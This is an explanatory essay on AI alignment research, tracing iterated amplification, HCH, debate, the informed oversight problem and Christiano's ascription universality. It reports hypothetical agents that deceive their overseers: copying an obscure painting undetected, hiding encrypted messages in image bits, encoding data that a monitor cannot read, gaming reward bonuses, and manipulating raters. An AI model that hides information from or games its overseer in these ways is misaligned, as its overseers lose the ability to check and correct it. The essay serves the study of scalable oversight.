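# Informed oversight and ascription universality: what an AI's overseer must know, from the first statements to eliciting latent knowledge

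## How amplification trains an AI with a stronger overseer

Informed oversight is the problem of ensuring that whoever evaluates an AI system knows everything the system knows that is relevant to how good its actions are. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and a small group around him worked on it between 2016 and 2020. In January 2019, Christiano tried to turn this requirement into a definition, which he called ascription universality. Both ideas are part of iterated amplification, a larger plan for training AI on work that people cannot judge unaided.

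Training an AI requires a training signal, meaning labels or scores that mark some of its outputs as better than others. A program can compute this signal for Go, and people can supply it for labeling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks for which neither source exists, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these jobs, or take in enough of what the AI observes to judge how well it did them. Several years of economic growth provide some evidence about a policy, but a model that gets feedback only every few years learns slowly. Developers therefore tend to train on something they can measure instead, such as users' reported satisfaction. A system under strong pressure to earn high ratings may then keep up a false appearance of success,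 or manipulate users into giving those ratings.

An overseer can sometimes judge work it could not do itself, because judging is often easier than doing. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, built a research program on that assumption. For example, the Go program AlphaGo turned a game in its favor with Move 37, which no human would have recommended, but anyone who knows the rules can see who won. They conceded that the assumption can fail for a yes-or-no question, where checking the answer may take as much work as finding it. They thought the assumption would hold again if the AI also had to explain its answer, but that works only as long as the person judging can follow the explanation.

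### One round, step by step

Iterated amplification trains an AI with an overseer that becomes stronger as the AI does. The *agent* is the model in training, and the *overseer* is the person or system that provides its training signal by evaluating its actions. In ordinary training from human feedback, the overseer is a person, H. In iterated amplification, the overseer is H together with several copies of the current agent, X. Christiano and colleagues write this team as Amplifyᴴ(X).

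One of their examples is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A round on that question might run as follows.

1. H reads the question, "Which of these two designs is better?", and instead of answering writes down narrower questions that would help:
   - Which design would be more useful to the people who ride it?
   - Which design would cost more in total?
   - What might go wrong with each design?
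2. A separate copy of X answers each subquestion. H may read one answer before writing the next subquestion. If a copy replies that the second design sends every line over a single bridge, H can ask how often that bridge closes.
3. H weighs the answers and combines them into a verdict. This takes value judgments as well as facts, for instance about how much extra waiting a given saving is worth.
4. The original question and H's verdict go into a training set, from which the next version of X learns to give such verdicts directly, without the team.

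Steps 1 to 3 are *amplification*, which combines a person and some weaker helpers into a stronger overseer. Step 4 is *distillation*, which trains one fast model to match the slow team's performance.

X has to be trained on the subquestions in the same way. H can split "Which design would cost more in total?" into questions about construction, maintenance and the disruption that building work causes. In a later round, one copy of X can then answer the cost question roughly as well as a whole team could earlier. At the very beginning X answers at random, so H has to ignore it and answer whatever a person can answer alone. X learns those easy answers, which makes the team slightly better and gives X slightly better answers to learn from. Training can continue even if the split is inefficient, for example if ten copies working together do only ten percent better than one.

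*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarizing Christiano's proposal, compares the procedure to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing itself. AlphaGo Zero's network suggests moves, a computationally intensive search through possible continuations improves on them, and the network then learns to predict the search's final moves. The rules of Go determine who won, but the transit question has no such rules for judging an answer. The procedure needs a human because what counts as a good answer is implicit in how H splits the question and puts the pieces back together.

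The guest post also lists conditions that the scheme would have to meet. Neither distillation nor amplification may introduce aims that the human does not have, and at least some people must be able to keep extending their abilities without limit, given enough time and helpers. The scheme must also be *competitive*, meaning that it produces systems about as capable and cheap as unsafe methods do, since otherwise competition will push developers toward the unsafe methods. An amplified agent should be competitive when in use, because it is an ordinary model trained in an unusual way. The post leaves open whether the training would cost too much.

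Competitiveness can leave H unable to follow the training. Issawiki's *My understanding of how IDA works*, one person's notes, describes late rounds in which the agents split questions and combine answers better than H can. They occasionally consult H on matters of taste, but H no longer has any idea what is going on. If this picture is right, safety in the late rounds depends on whether each team of agents understands the agent it is training, because no person could notice if it did not.

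### Imitation and reward

Step 4 can work in two ways. *Distillation by imitation* trains the agent to reproduce the team's answer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the resulting scheme imitative amplification and defines it as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), a human who answers questions with access to M. In *distillation by reward*, the agent proposes an answer, the team scores it, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) makes high-scoring answers more common.

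Imitation and reward update the agent differently. For a given question, let p(a) be the probability that the agent gives answer a. Imitation changes the agent's parameters in the direction ∇log p(a\*), which makes the team's own answer a\* more likely. With reward, the agent gives an answer a, the team scores it R(a), and the parameters change by R(a)·∇log p(a). Reward requires the team only to recognize a good answer, not to produce one, so the agent can find strategies that its overseer never used and might not have thought of.

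William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, played down the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning. He argued that with unlimited computing power, both methods arrive at the answer the amplified overseer would rate highest, since a human whom the agent imitates may also search through many answers and keep the best. Rohin Shah and Wei Dai replied that this was not really imitation. The argument does reintroduce search, and an overseer who searches only a little, perhaps out of caution, gives the agent a much less extreme example to copy. Christiano said in the same discussion that he usually mentions reinforcement learning as the intended method when he describes the scheme.

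He preferred reinforcement learning for two reasons. A team may become so capable that the model in training cannot copy it closely, and a near-copy of a skilled performance can be a bad performance. Reinforcement learning can also improve on poor human demonstrations. But Dai pointed out that if the overseer rates some bad answer highly, long enough training will eventually sample that answer and make it more likely, until the agent gives it most of the time. William_S agreed, and thought that imitation faced the same problem. He hoped for one of two solutions, though he said that both still had to be worked out: an overseer that spends more computing power on each new sample, or one so strict that it rejects many good answers in order to let no bad one through.

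### HCH, max-HCH and debate

The ideal that repeated rounds of imitation approach has a name, HCH, which stands recursively for "Humans Consulting HCH". In January 2016 Christiano, writing as paulfchristiano in *Humans consulting HCH*, described a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on. If h(q, M) is the answer that the human gives to question q with the help of machine M, then

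HCH(q) = h(q, HCH).

The result is a tree of people. If each of them asks three subquestions, the tenth layer down holds 59,049 copies of Hugh, each of whom needs to do only a modest amount of work. Nobody can build the whole tree. For the version that uses a learned predictor of Hugh, a comment under the post explains that this is because each layer needs its own training process and the definition requires infinitely many layers. HCH is useful for asking what amplification could achieve if everything went well. If HCH cannot answer some question, imitating ever larger teams of the same people is unlikely to help.

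In *max-HCH*, an optimizer takes over the choice of answer, and the human only rates:

max-HCH(q) = the answer a that maximizes h("How good is a as an answer to q?", max-HCH).

Christiano defined max-HCH relative to whatever learning algorithm is available. In the idealized case, the optimizer is perfect and always finds the contribution that the human would rate as most useful. HCH is the limit of distillation by imitation, and max-HCH is the limit of distillation by reward. In 2016, Christiano's intuition was that max-HCH could probably be as capable as the learning algorithm underneath it, and that a version built on predicting the human probably could not. He did not know whether either would continue to reflect the human's judgment. A more guarded human would make the system safer but less capable, and he left open whether a prudent person could make it both safe and capable.

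In *debate*, a related scheme that Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers before a human judge, and training rewards the one that persuades the judge. The hope is that a false claim has a weak point, that the opponent will find it, and that the dispute will narrow until the judge can settle it. Christiano tried a version by hand in which two debaters disagree about what a picture shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointed ears, the other says it has no such ears, and they argue over smaller and smaller features until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds he believed the honest side could win quite easily. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI alignment, that the scheme is closely related to iterated amplification. Both break a large question into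 small ones, but in amplification an independent copy of the agent answers each subquestion, whereas in debate a debater with a side to defend answers it.

### The 2018 experiment

In October 2018 Christiano and colleagues reported a first test of amplification, on five algorithmic puzzles. One gives the agent a permutation of up to 64 elements, which is a table of where each element moves, and asks where an element x ends up after k moves. This question can be split into smaller ones. To find where x is after twelve moves, one can ask where it is after six, then where an element starting from that position goes in six more. The other four puzzles were to work out the value of a variable from a chain of definitions, to sum a function over all inputs that fit a pattern, to find the distance between two points in a network, and to find the root of the tree containing a given point.

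A hand-written algorithm, rather than a human, played the role of H and received correct answers to the most basic questions, such as where an element goes in a single move. To call this algorithm less often, the researchers trained a second neural network to predict how the algorithm would split questions and combine answers. The agent was a Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and it learned to imitate the answers that this second network and copies of the agent produced together. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model directly on the correct answers.

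Amplification solved all five puzzles, with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question. The direct method used tens of millions of correct examples. Amplification used no correct answers to the full questions and called the splitting algorithm between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle. Training stayed stable, though it could easily have gone wrong because the agent was learning from a team of copies of itself, whose answers changed whenever it changed.

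The researchers acknowledged that this established little about real work. They already knew how to split their puzzles, so the results did not show whether people can split messy tasks. The experiments also could not test whether an overseer understands a learned model. The algorithm in H's place never examined how the agent reached its answers. It didn't need to, because the splits were correct by construction and anyone could check the final answers against the truth. The agent also did not train on reward, so training did not push it toward answers that merely looked good. A test of understanding would need a case where the agent knows something its overseer does not, and where that knowledge changes which answer is best.

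### What amplification leaves open

Christiano opened *Towards formalizing universality* by asking whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works even though humans fundamentally cannot understand it. The transit question splits easily into smaller questions. The Issawiki notes express a suspicion that many tasks would not, and that one of the pieces would hold all the difficulty. Christiano and colleagues replied to doubts of this kind by pointing to human organizations, which often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives that copies of a model would not have. This is decent evidence that teams help, but much weaker evidence that a team of people with limited time and knowledge could match any line of reasoning that works, including one that a training process found and no person ever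 wrote down.

Even a team with no such ceiling might not know what a trained model has learned. Christiano and colleagues expected that an agent would often solve a problem by applying rules of thumb to the whole of it, rather than splitting it up as was done to generate the training data. Imitation specifies the agent's answers but not how it reaches them. *An overview of 11 proposals* adds a check to imitative amplification, in which Amp(M) inspects M at intervals during training, but the check is only as good as Amp(M)'s understanding of what it finds. The gap between what the agent and its overseer know matters more under distillation by reward, because training then searches for answers that score well, and an answer whose flaw only the agent can see will score well. An overseer made of several copies of an earlier agent may well be smarter than the new agent and still lack the fact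 that exposes the flaw, and getting that fact to the overseer is the informed oversight problem.

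## 2016 to 2018: the informed oversight problem

Christiano's blog post *Adequate oversight* argues that an overseer who starts out better informed than an agent can still lose track of what the agent knows. While it works, the agent may think of an argument that the overseer has not found. The overseer can miss this argument even if it puts in much more effort than the agent. Suppose that a million considerations bear on a transit plan, and that the overseer examines a thousand of them at random and the agent examines ten at random. There is a 99 percent chance that the overseer has missed all ten of the agent's considerations.

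### The copied picture

In March 2016, Christiano's post *The informed oversight problem* restated this worry as a problem about two agents. Agent A receives an input x and chooses an action y. Agent B, the overseer, looks at both and returns a reward, B(x, y), and training searches for the version of A that gets the most reward. B cares about the action's true value, U(x, y), but may not be able to work it out. The task is to change the procedure so that A maximizes U as well as it can.

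Suppose that A's job is to make original art, but it could instead take an obscure painting and alter it a little. B would give the copy a score of zero if it recognized the source. A needs to know only one painting to do this, but B would have to compare the result with every painting there is, so B may miss the copying even if it is much more intelligent than A. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example with a novel. A simple rewriting scheme could hide the copying from a text search, even though any reader with the two books side by side would see it.

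Their paper was a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and informed oversight was one of its eight topics. MIRI's July announcement, *New paper* (2016), matched it with "scalable oversight", a topic on another agenda that Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others had put out that year. Taylor and colleagues thought the two problems were related but slightly different. Scalable oversight deals with feedback that takes too many resources to give often, while informed oversight deals with a system that is complex and may be deceptive, even if the overseer can give feedback often. For example, an overseer who could spend a week on every picture could still fail to notice that one was copied.

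### Looking inside the agent, or asking it to explain

In his post, Christiano tried several ways of making A more transparent, but none satisfied him. The most direct is to let B see A's thinking along with its action. B might then notice the obscure painting if it appears in that thinking. Jessica Taylor, the lead author of the MIRI agenda, considered this approach in *Informed oversight*, a March 2016 entry on Arbital, a site for explaining technical ideas. She granted that B could then use all the information A has, but only if B understood something about how A's thinking is organized. She wanted a solution that assumed very little about that organization.

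The tools available in 2016 gave B little help. Taylor and colleagues reviewed one method that uses a simple linear rule to approximate a classifier near a single decision, showing which features of the input mattered most. Other researchers built models small enough to read in full, such as short lists of rules for medical predictions. Taylor and colleagues called such work a good first step, but said it did not yet deal with a highly capable system that might manipulate its supervisors or get around them. They also thought it was unclear whether methods that treat the system as a black box would scale to such systems.

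A could also produce a report along with its action. For a story, the report might list the works that the story refers to or copies from. Taylor and colleagues credited Christiano with the suggestion, but did not know what form a report should take in general. A list of sources exposes plagiarism, but not a message hidden in the text or a third offense that nobody has thought of. After Taylor's talk, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), someone in the audience asked whether the report would raise the same concerns as the story.

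It is also hard to decide how much to reward a report. If A's reward depends only on B's final opinion of the action, A does best to leave the source out. Christiano considered adding a bonus based on how informative the report is. Suppose B values an original picture at 1, and values a copy at 1 until B learns the source, then at 0. With a bonus of 0.5 for revealing a source, A gets 0.5 if it copies and reveals the source and 1 if it copies and hides the source, so it hides the source. With a bonus of 2, A gets 2 for copying and revealing the source, but only 1 for an original, which has no source to reveal. A then has a reason to copy so that it has something to reveal. A comment under the entry on Arbital makes the same objection, that an agent that picks both the action and the report will pick actions that give it a lot to report.

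Christiano later said that by the end of 2016 he no longer thought informed oversight was the most serious problem, but he returned to it in 2019 and stated it more broadly.

### Why more computing power does not help

Taylor's Arbital entry gives a condition that B's rewards would have to meet. It leaves out the input and writes B(y) for the reward and U(y) for the true value. B(y) must be an *efficient estimate* of U(y) relative to A, which means roughly that A cannot foresee B's mistakes. With E_A for the average over everything A considers possible, one way to write this is

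E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(y)] for every action y that A could take.

B can make large errors under this condition, as long as A cannot predict their direction. An agent that maximizes its reward is then also trying to maximize true value, as far as it knows. The copied picture violates the condition because A expects a reward of 1 for something it knows to be worth 0.

Even a powerful B can fail to satisfy the condition. In Taylor's toy problems, B fails because A thinks of something while choosing y that B does not think of.

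- **Sudoku.** A has to hand in part of a solution to a puzzle that has many solutions, and the part is valuable only if someone could complete it. A solves the whole puzzle and hands in a few rows. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions do not match A's rows, so it cannot tell whether those rows lead anywhere.
- **A string with a hidden origin.** A one-way function O is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse. SHA-256, a standard function in cryptography, is an example. A string y is valuable if it equals O(111x) for some x, meaning that A put three ones in front of some string x and applied the function. A can do this in an instant. B sees only y and cannot tell whether such an x exists.
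- **Cat pictures.** A has to draw cats without hiding messages in them.
- **A string without a hidden origin.** This reverses the one-way function problem. Now y is valuable if it does *not* equal O(111x) for any short x. An honest A picks a string at random, but B cannot distinguish that string from one that A made by choosing a short x at random and applying O.

The one-way function gives an estimate of the computing power B would need. A made its string by applying O once. If x is 100 bits long, B would have 2¹⁰⁰ candidates to test, or about 10³⁰. At a billion billion per second, trying them all would take some 40,000 years.

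A can defeat B even more completely in the cat picture example. Taylor and colleagues had A hide its message in the lowest-order bits of the image, which barely affect how it looks and would be random in a picture without a message. A encrypts the message with the public key of a third party, C. Only C has the private key needed to decrypt it, and a well-encrypted message looks like random bits. B therefore has to give every cat picture the same score, so it either rewards the pictures with messages or fails to reward the ones without.

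A comment under the Arbital entry divides these cases by whether a short proof can show that an answer is good or only that it is bad. In the Sudoku problem, and in the problem where a hidden origin makes the string valuable, A can prove that its answer is good by handing over the full grid or the string x. B can check either quickly, so it is easy to reward A for supplying the proof. In the cat picture and reversed string problems, the only short proof is one that an answer is bad, and A holds it. The comment adds that realistic cases will have many arguments on both sides, and it restates the problem as how to elicit the negative ones. I think this is the most useful lesson anyone drew from the toy problems, because it explains why asking A to justify itself is not enough.

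### Rewarding variety

Taylor herself tried to solve the problem with a different reward. In *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective*, she traced part of the trouble to A having many strategies that B rates equally highly, so that nothing stops A from picking a bad one. Her remedy was to make the best strategy unique. A chooses a probability distribution d over answers instead of a single answer, and its reward includes a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely d spreads its probability. With a reference distribution q and a constant λ that sets the size of the bonus, the best choice has the form

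d(y) ∝ q(y) · exp(B(y)/λ).

A then has to produce the whole range of answers that B likes, in fixed proportions, rather than just a narrow subset. This looks promising for the reversed string problem, because a truly random 256-bit string has 256 bits of entropy, whereas a string that A computes from a random 100-bit x has at most 100.

Christiano replied that somebody has to measure the entropy. The natural way is to train another model to estimate how likely each answer is under d, but that model cannot distinguish A's computed strings from random ones any better than B can. He also doubted that the ideal solution would be good, because good plans may be tightly constrained, while plans with a subtle bug in one step can vary freely in all the others, so a bonus for variety would favor the buggy plans. Taylor agreed that someone would have to design each problem so that the favored distribution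 was desirable. She proposed having A build its answers out of reversible steps whose entropy is easy to compute, with a penalty for any leftover bits, but conceded that this failed on the one-way function.

### Saunders's first attempt: pay for each explanation once

William Saunders, posting as William_S, returned to the conflict between looking good and explaining oneself in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*. Saunders proposed that the overseer, B, score each action before reading the accompanying explanation, using what it had learned from all previous explanations. B would then reward the explanation only to the extent that it contained something B could not already have worked out.

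With the numbers used above, an agent A that copies a painting and reveals the source now gets 1 for the picture, which B scored before learning it was copied, and 0.5 for the explanation. This is more than A would get by keeping quiet. The next time A tries the same trick, B recognizes it and gives no reward for either part. Because each action is a separate training episode, A has no reason to hold an explanation back for later. Once A has explained a trick well enough, the trick no longer earns a reward, so A stops using it.

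The scheme requires explanations that generalize. If A reveals only that this picture copies that painting, it can copy another painting tomorrow. B has to learn something about the whole class of copies, for example a sign in the record of A's computation that tends to appear when A is copying. Saunders listed the places where this could fail:

- A earns a high reward for each kind of explanation only once, which gives training very little to learn from.
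- A may be able to carry out a trick well before it can explain it. During that time the agent is misaligned and B cannot detect it.
- Some deceptive actions may have no explanation that generalizes.

The encrypted cat pictures look like a case of the last kind. A can tell B that messages are sometimes hidden in the lowest-order bits, but B still won't be able to identify which future pictures contain one.

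### Saunders's second attempt: punish in proportion to the odds of escape

The other proposal, Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, does not need A to explain anything. It starts from Jeremy Bentham's principle that the less certain a punishment is, the larger it has to be. B needs a check that catches a forbidden action with some probability above zero, however small, and a penalty inversely proportional to that probability.

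His example is an agent that writes critical essays with the help of a library, which it must not plagiarize. Suppose the library holds 10,000 books and B compares each essay with 100 of them, drawn at random. If A copied one book, B has a 1 percent chance of drawing it. Let copying gain A a reward of 1, and let P be the penalty if B finds the source. A's expected reward for copying is

1 − 0.01 × P,

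which is negative only if P is greater than 100. (If B also takes back the gain of 1 when it catches A, any penalty above 99 is enough.) In general, a gain g and a detection probability p call for a penalty above g/p. B never has to read the whole library, and an agent that knows it is copying will expect to lose by it.

This works only if A correctly takes the altered reward into account, an assumption Saunders stated. A planner that reads the rules could do so, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to incur the penalty first, and one that copies in a hundred episodes has a 37 percent chance of never being caught. The problem gets worse as detection becomes rarer. B could check for the 100-bit string x by guessing, but the penalty would then have to exceed 10³⁰, and no training run would ever incur it.

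Saunders gave more attention to an agent that is unsure whether it has done anything wrong. A may not have time to read the whole library, and it may resemble a book by accident. Suppose the penalty is 150. An essay on Shakespeare is worth 1, and an essay on an obscure blog post is worth 0.5. Each has a 20 percent chance of accidental plagiarism, but the Shakespeare essay would then resemble five books and the other essay only one. B's sample would catch the Shakespeare essay about 5 percent of the time and the other essay 1 percent of the time. The expected rewards are

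- Shakespeare: 1 − 0.2 × 0.05 × 150 = −0.5
- blog post: 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.01 × 150 = 0.2

A writes the essay about the blog post, even though that essay is less valuable and no less likely to be plagiarized. The penalty has trained A to favor plagiarism that is hard to detect.

If B knew the probability p of detecting plagiarism in each essay, it could correct this by setting each penalty to 1.5/p, which is 30 for the Shakespeare essay and 150 for the other. p then cancels out of the expected penalty, which is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 for both essays, and A chooses Shakespeare. Saunders called it unrealistic to assume that B knows p and suggested using a low estimate instead, which errs toward penalties that are too large. A would still never gain by knowingly plagiarizing, but some of its excessive caution would remain.

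It is also unclear what B should sample from outside the library example. Saunders proposed forbidding any action that B would rate lower after hearing some explanation, and drawing the explanations at random from all strings of text up to a certain length. B could ignore most of these as gibberish, but he noted that a few might convince B that a safe action was forbidden. His alternative was to sample locations in A's memory. This helps only if B can recognize an offense when it sees one, so the method still depends on the transparency it was supposed to replace.

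Saunders also designed a small experiment, described in *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, to produce the problem on purpose. An agent rewrites data to remove a sensitive variable, and an overseer tests the result by trying to predict the variable. The agent is also rewarded for recovering the variable itself, so Saunders expected it to find an encoding that was easy for it to read and hard for the overseer. A copy of the agent's decoder would be a perfect explanation of the encoding. The agent could choose how much noise to add to the copy it gave the overseer, and the amount of noise would measure its honesty.

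### 2018: how much the human may see

These proposals are all meant to give the overseer more information. By 2018 Christiano was also considering an overseer whose human members would see very little. Saunders thought readers of Christiano's work were confusing two conceptions of the overseer, which he named high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight.

In *high-bandwidth oversight*, a person receives a task in ordinary language, with any accompanying documents or images, and has between fifteen minutes and a day to work on it. They can read as much as time allows, delegate parts of the task and review the results. The main requirement is that they try to be helpful.

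In *low-bandwidth oversight*, each person may see only inputs from a limited set. The limit applies to the original question and to the answers to subquestions. A person can pass larger pieces of information to another copy without looking at them. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and that one of 10³⁰ probably would not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word phrases, and 10³⁰ is a hundred times the number of possible seven-word phrases.

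The limit is this severe for security reasons. Some input might corrupt whoever sees it: a misleading philosophical argument, a blackmail threat, or an image that exploits a quirk of human perception. A corrupted overseer could pass the same input on to others. Large trees make this more likely. If each of the 59,049 people in the tenth layer of an HCH tree had a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting such an input, about six of them would. No team could check 10³⁰ inputs, but with only 10⁸, developers could hope to verify that none of them does any harm. At one minute per input, this would take one person about 190 years, which is feasible for a large team.

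Saunders pointed out that a person who can receive only a fixed set of inputs is equivalent to a lookup table, because one could record the person's response to each input and use the record instead. Anyone who doubts that a very large arrangement of lookup tables could do a task should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could do it.

The restriction prevents the overseer from using knowledge that people have but can't spell out. A translator who reads a whole sentence draws on a feel for both languages that they could not write down as rules, and most of that is useless if they see only two words at a time. Christiano accepted that such an overseer would translate worse than a person, but thought it could learn to make safe use of outside help, such as human translators. His game about the cat picture, in which an argument over pointed ears came down to a single pixel, was also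 evidence that small pieces can sometimes be enough, though the process looks nothing like a person recognizing a cat. Saunders concluded that in low-bandwidth oversight, humans first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI learns from the result rather than really learning to reason from humans.

Much of that work would have to come before training starts. A high-bandwidth overseer can apply common sense to a philosophical question when it arises, but a low-bandwidth one needs a procedure in advance. Every step of that procedure also has to be safe. Saunders gave the example of splitting "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" This reasonable-looking split yields an action optimized for an approximate model of the user, which may be wrong. He came away more nervous about Christiano's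 plan. He also warned against double counting, where people find amplification plausible because they imagine the high-bandwidth version, then add Christiano's confidence, which was mostly about the low-bandwidth one.

Wei Dai used a translation example to press the point about lost knowledge. A sentence has two possible meanings, the target language forces a choice, and the system chooses wrongly. A large tree of subquestions had estimated the likelihood of each meaning. A programmer debugging ordinary translation software can ask whether an intermediate result makes sense to a speaker of the language, but nobody in these trees sees enough to ask that. Dai also argued that if the people in the tree lack some concept from linguistics, the system would have to reinvent it, which amounts to doing science.

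Christiano answered that amplification had to match an ordinary agent trained by reinforcement learning, which doesn't do science either. Amplification should find the same working rules of thumb as that agent and then confirm that they are safe. He added that for any of this to succeed, amplification would probably have to reproduce or verify all or most of the trained model's implicit thinking, because informed oversight depends on it.

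## January 2019: a definition of knowing everything a computation knows

Checking whether an overseer meets the standard in Christiano's answer to Dai requires a definition of what a model knows and of what it would take for someone else to know at least as much. Christiano proposed one in January 2019, in *Towards formalizing universality*. It compares a question-answering system A, such as an amplified team or a debate with its judge, with a computation C, which can be any program. He chose the awkward name *ascription universality* partly to mark the definition as preliminary and partly to save better names for better definitions he hoped would follow.

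### What A believes and what C believes

A's beliefs are easier to define. One chooses a language, such as English with arbitrarily long compound terms, and asks A questions in it. If A replies that there are probably infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13), then that is what A believes. Christiano did not offer this as a general account of belief, since it would give wrong results for someone who speaks only Spanish or someone who lies. But people plan to consult A, so what matters to them is what it tells them.

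Asking is not enough for C. C might be a chess program with no language at all, or a model that keeps something back. Christiano therefore allowed many *ascription procedures*, which are ways of saying what a computation believes from its answers, its choices or its inner workings. He gave several examples:

- **Answers.** One can put questions to C in some encoding and take its answers at face value, or ask what beliefs about hidden facts would explain them.
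- **Choices.** One can assume that C is trying to achieve something and ask what it would have to believe for its outputs to make sense. If a chess program is trying to win, its moves might show that it believes Black wins a certain line of play, or that a pawn is worth three tempi (a tempo is the time it takes to make one move).
- **Dependence on facts.** One can ask how C would have behaved if the facts were different. Suppose that a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had been composite. The program then "knows" that 113,327 is prime. Christiano was not sure that anyone could make this precise, because it means reasoning about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false.
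- **Conditions and parts.** A program that answers differently in Spanish and in English can have two sets of beliefs. A part of C that arranges data in memory can have beliefs of its own about how the rest of C will use the data.

These procedures only define what A has to match, and nobody is supposed to run them. Christiano thought that different procedures would give different results even for a human, with no fact about which is right, so he required A to do at least as well as the beliefs that come out of every reasonable procedure. For example, one can also interpret the chess program as trying to play like a human, which gives it beliefs about people rather than about winning. Christiano was happy to include strange interpretations like this one because crazier beliefs are easier to beat.

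The word "reasonable" is the least formal part of the definition. Christiano's rule of thumb was that the procedure must not do the hard work itself. If a procedure were allowed to factor an enormous number and ascribe the factors to a pocket calculator, A would have to factor the number too, even though the calculator contributed nothing. Rohin Shah, in a commentary on universality a year later, gave the example of a program that answers "yes" to everything. It answers "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that it believes the theorem.

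Adam Shimi, who published a long explanation of the definition in August 2020, suggested a standard from literary criticism. Umberto Eco held that readers can use a text to reject bad interpretations of it, even though no rule identifies the best one. Shimi's standard requires an ascription to explain the computation without contradicting it or being stronger than the computation justifies. This standard excludes a procedure that ascribes to a program every logical consequence of the facts it has stored. It helps with clear cases but is still not a definition.

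### Why accuracy is the wrong comparison

A set of beliefs can be written as a table of numbers giving the value the believer expects each quantity to have. Let 𝔼¹ be A's table and 𝔼² the table that some procedure ascribes to C. Christiano pointed out that requiring 𝔼¹ to be more accurate than 𝔼² on every quantity is too strict a test of whether A is better informed than C, because even someone who knows everything C knows and one more true fact can't pass it.

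For example, someone rolls a fair die and it shows 5. One person knows only that the die is fair. Another also learns that it shows at least 4, so it must be 4, 5 or 6.

| Claim | First person | Second person | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The die shows 5 | 1/6 | 1/3 | true |
| The die shows 2 | 1/6 | 0 | false |
| The die shows an odd number | 1/2 | 1/3 | true |

The second person knows more and is closer to the truth on the first two claims. On the third, the extra fact lowers the probability that the number is odd from 1/2 to 1/3, although it is odd. New information almost always moves some estimates the wrong way.

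Christiano also considered comparing what A and C know instead of what they believe. This would exclude lucky guesses, but he had no definition of knowledge or justified belief.

### Epistemic dominance

His solution was to ask whose beliefs a third party would follow. This third party is the *observer*, for example the people who have to decide whether to rely on A. The observer has a table of expectations too, written 𝔼 without a number. For this observer, 𝔼¹ *epistemically dominates* 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ,

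𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

The symbols mean the following:

- X is anything that someone might want to estimate, as long as its value stays within fixed limits. For a yes-or-no claim, X is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so the expected value of X is the probability of the claim.
- 𝔼¹[X] is A's estimate of X. The observer may not know this estimate, so it is itself an uncertain number that the observer can have expectations about.
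- Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) is a piece of information about the two tables, such as "A puts X at about 0.6 and C puts it at about 0.9". The vertical bar means "given that".

The left side is therefore the observer's own estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is what the observer then expects A's estimate to be. The equation requires the two to be equal, no matter what the observer learns about the beliefs of A and C. In particular, an observer who learns A's estimate has to adopt it, even after learning that C disagrees.

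Suppose that X is 1 if a server has a hidden backdoor that would let an attacker take it over. The observer can't read the server's code but has good reason to trust C about backdoors. C's probability for a backdoor is 0.9, while A's is 0.5 because A did not detect what C detected. The observer learns both numbers and still trusts C, so the left side of the equation is 0.9. The right side is 0.5, so A does not dominate C.

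Now suppose that A has found the same evidence as C and its estimate is also 0.9. Both sides are then 0.9, so the equation holds for this X and this Φ. A dominates C only if the equation holds for every X and Φ, but this case doesn't rule that out. The equation can also hold when A disagrees with C. Perhaps A has read the code and found that C's warning rests mostly on a harmless feature, so A's estimate is 0.6. If the observer trusts A's reading over C's, both sides are 0.6.

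The role of Φ is easiest to see with a whole batch of servers. Suppose that C gives a probability of 0.9 for half of them and 0.1 for the other half, that the observer trusts C on each, and that A says 0.5 every time. For a randomly chosen server, before the observer learns what C thinks, the observer's probability of a backdoor is

½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5,

which is exactly what A says. A appears to have no fault at all. The fault becomes visible only when Φ includes C's belief about the particular server, because the observer's estimate then moves to 0.9 or 0.1 and A's stays at 0.5. An overseer can be right on average and still know nothing of what its agent knows.

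This is close to the condition that Taylor had placed on an overseer's rewards in 2016, which allowed errors as long as the agent could not predict their direction. But Taylor averaged over what the agent expects, while Christiano averaged over what an outside observer expects after learning about the agent. A commenter under *Towards formalizing universality* noticed that Christiano's condition also resembles Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of efficiency.

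### Lucky guesses and self-reference

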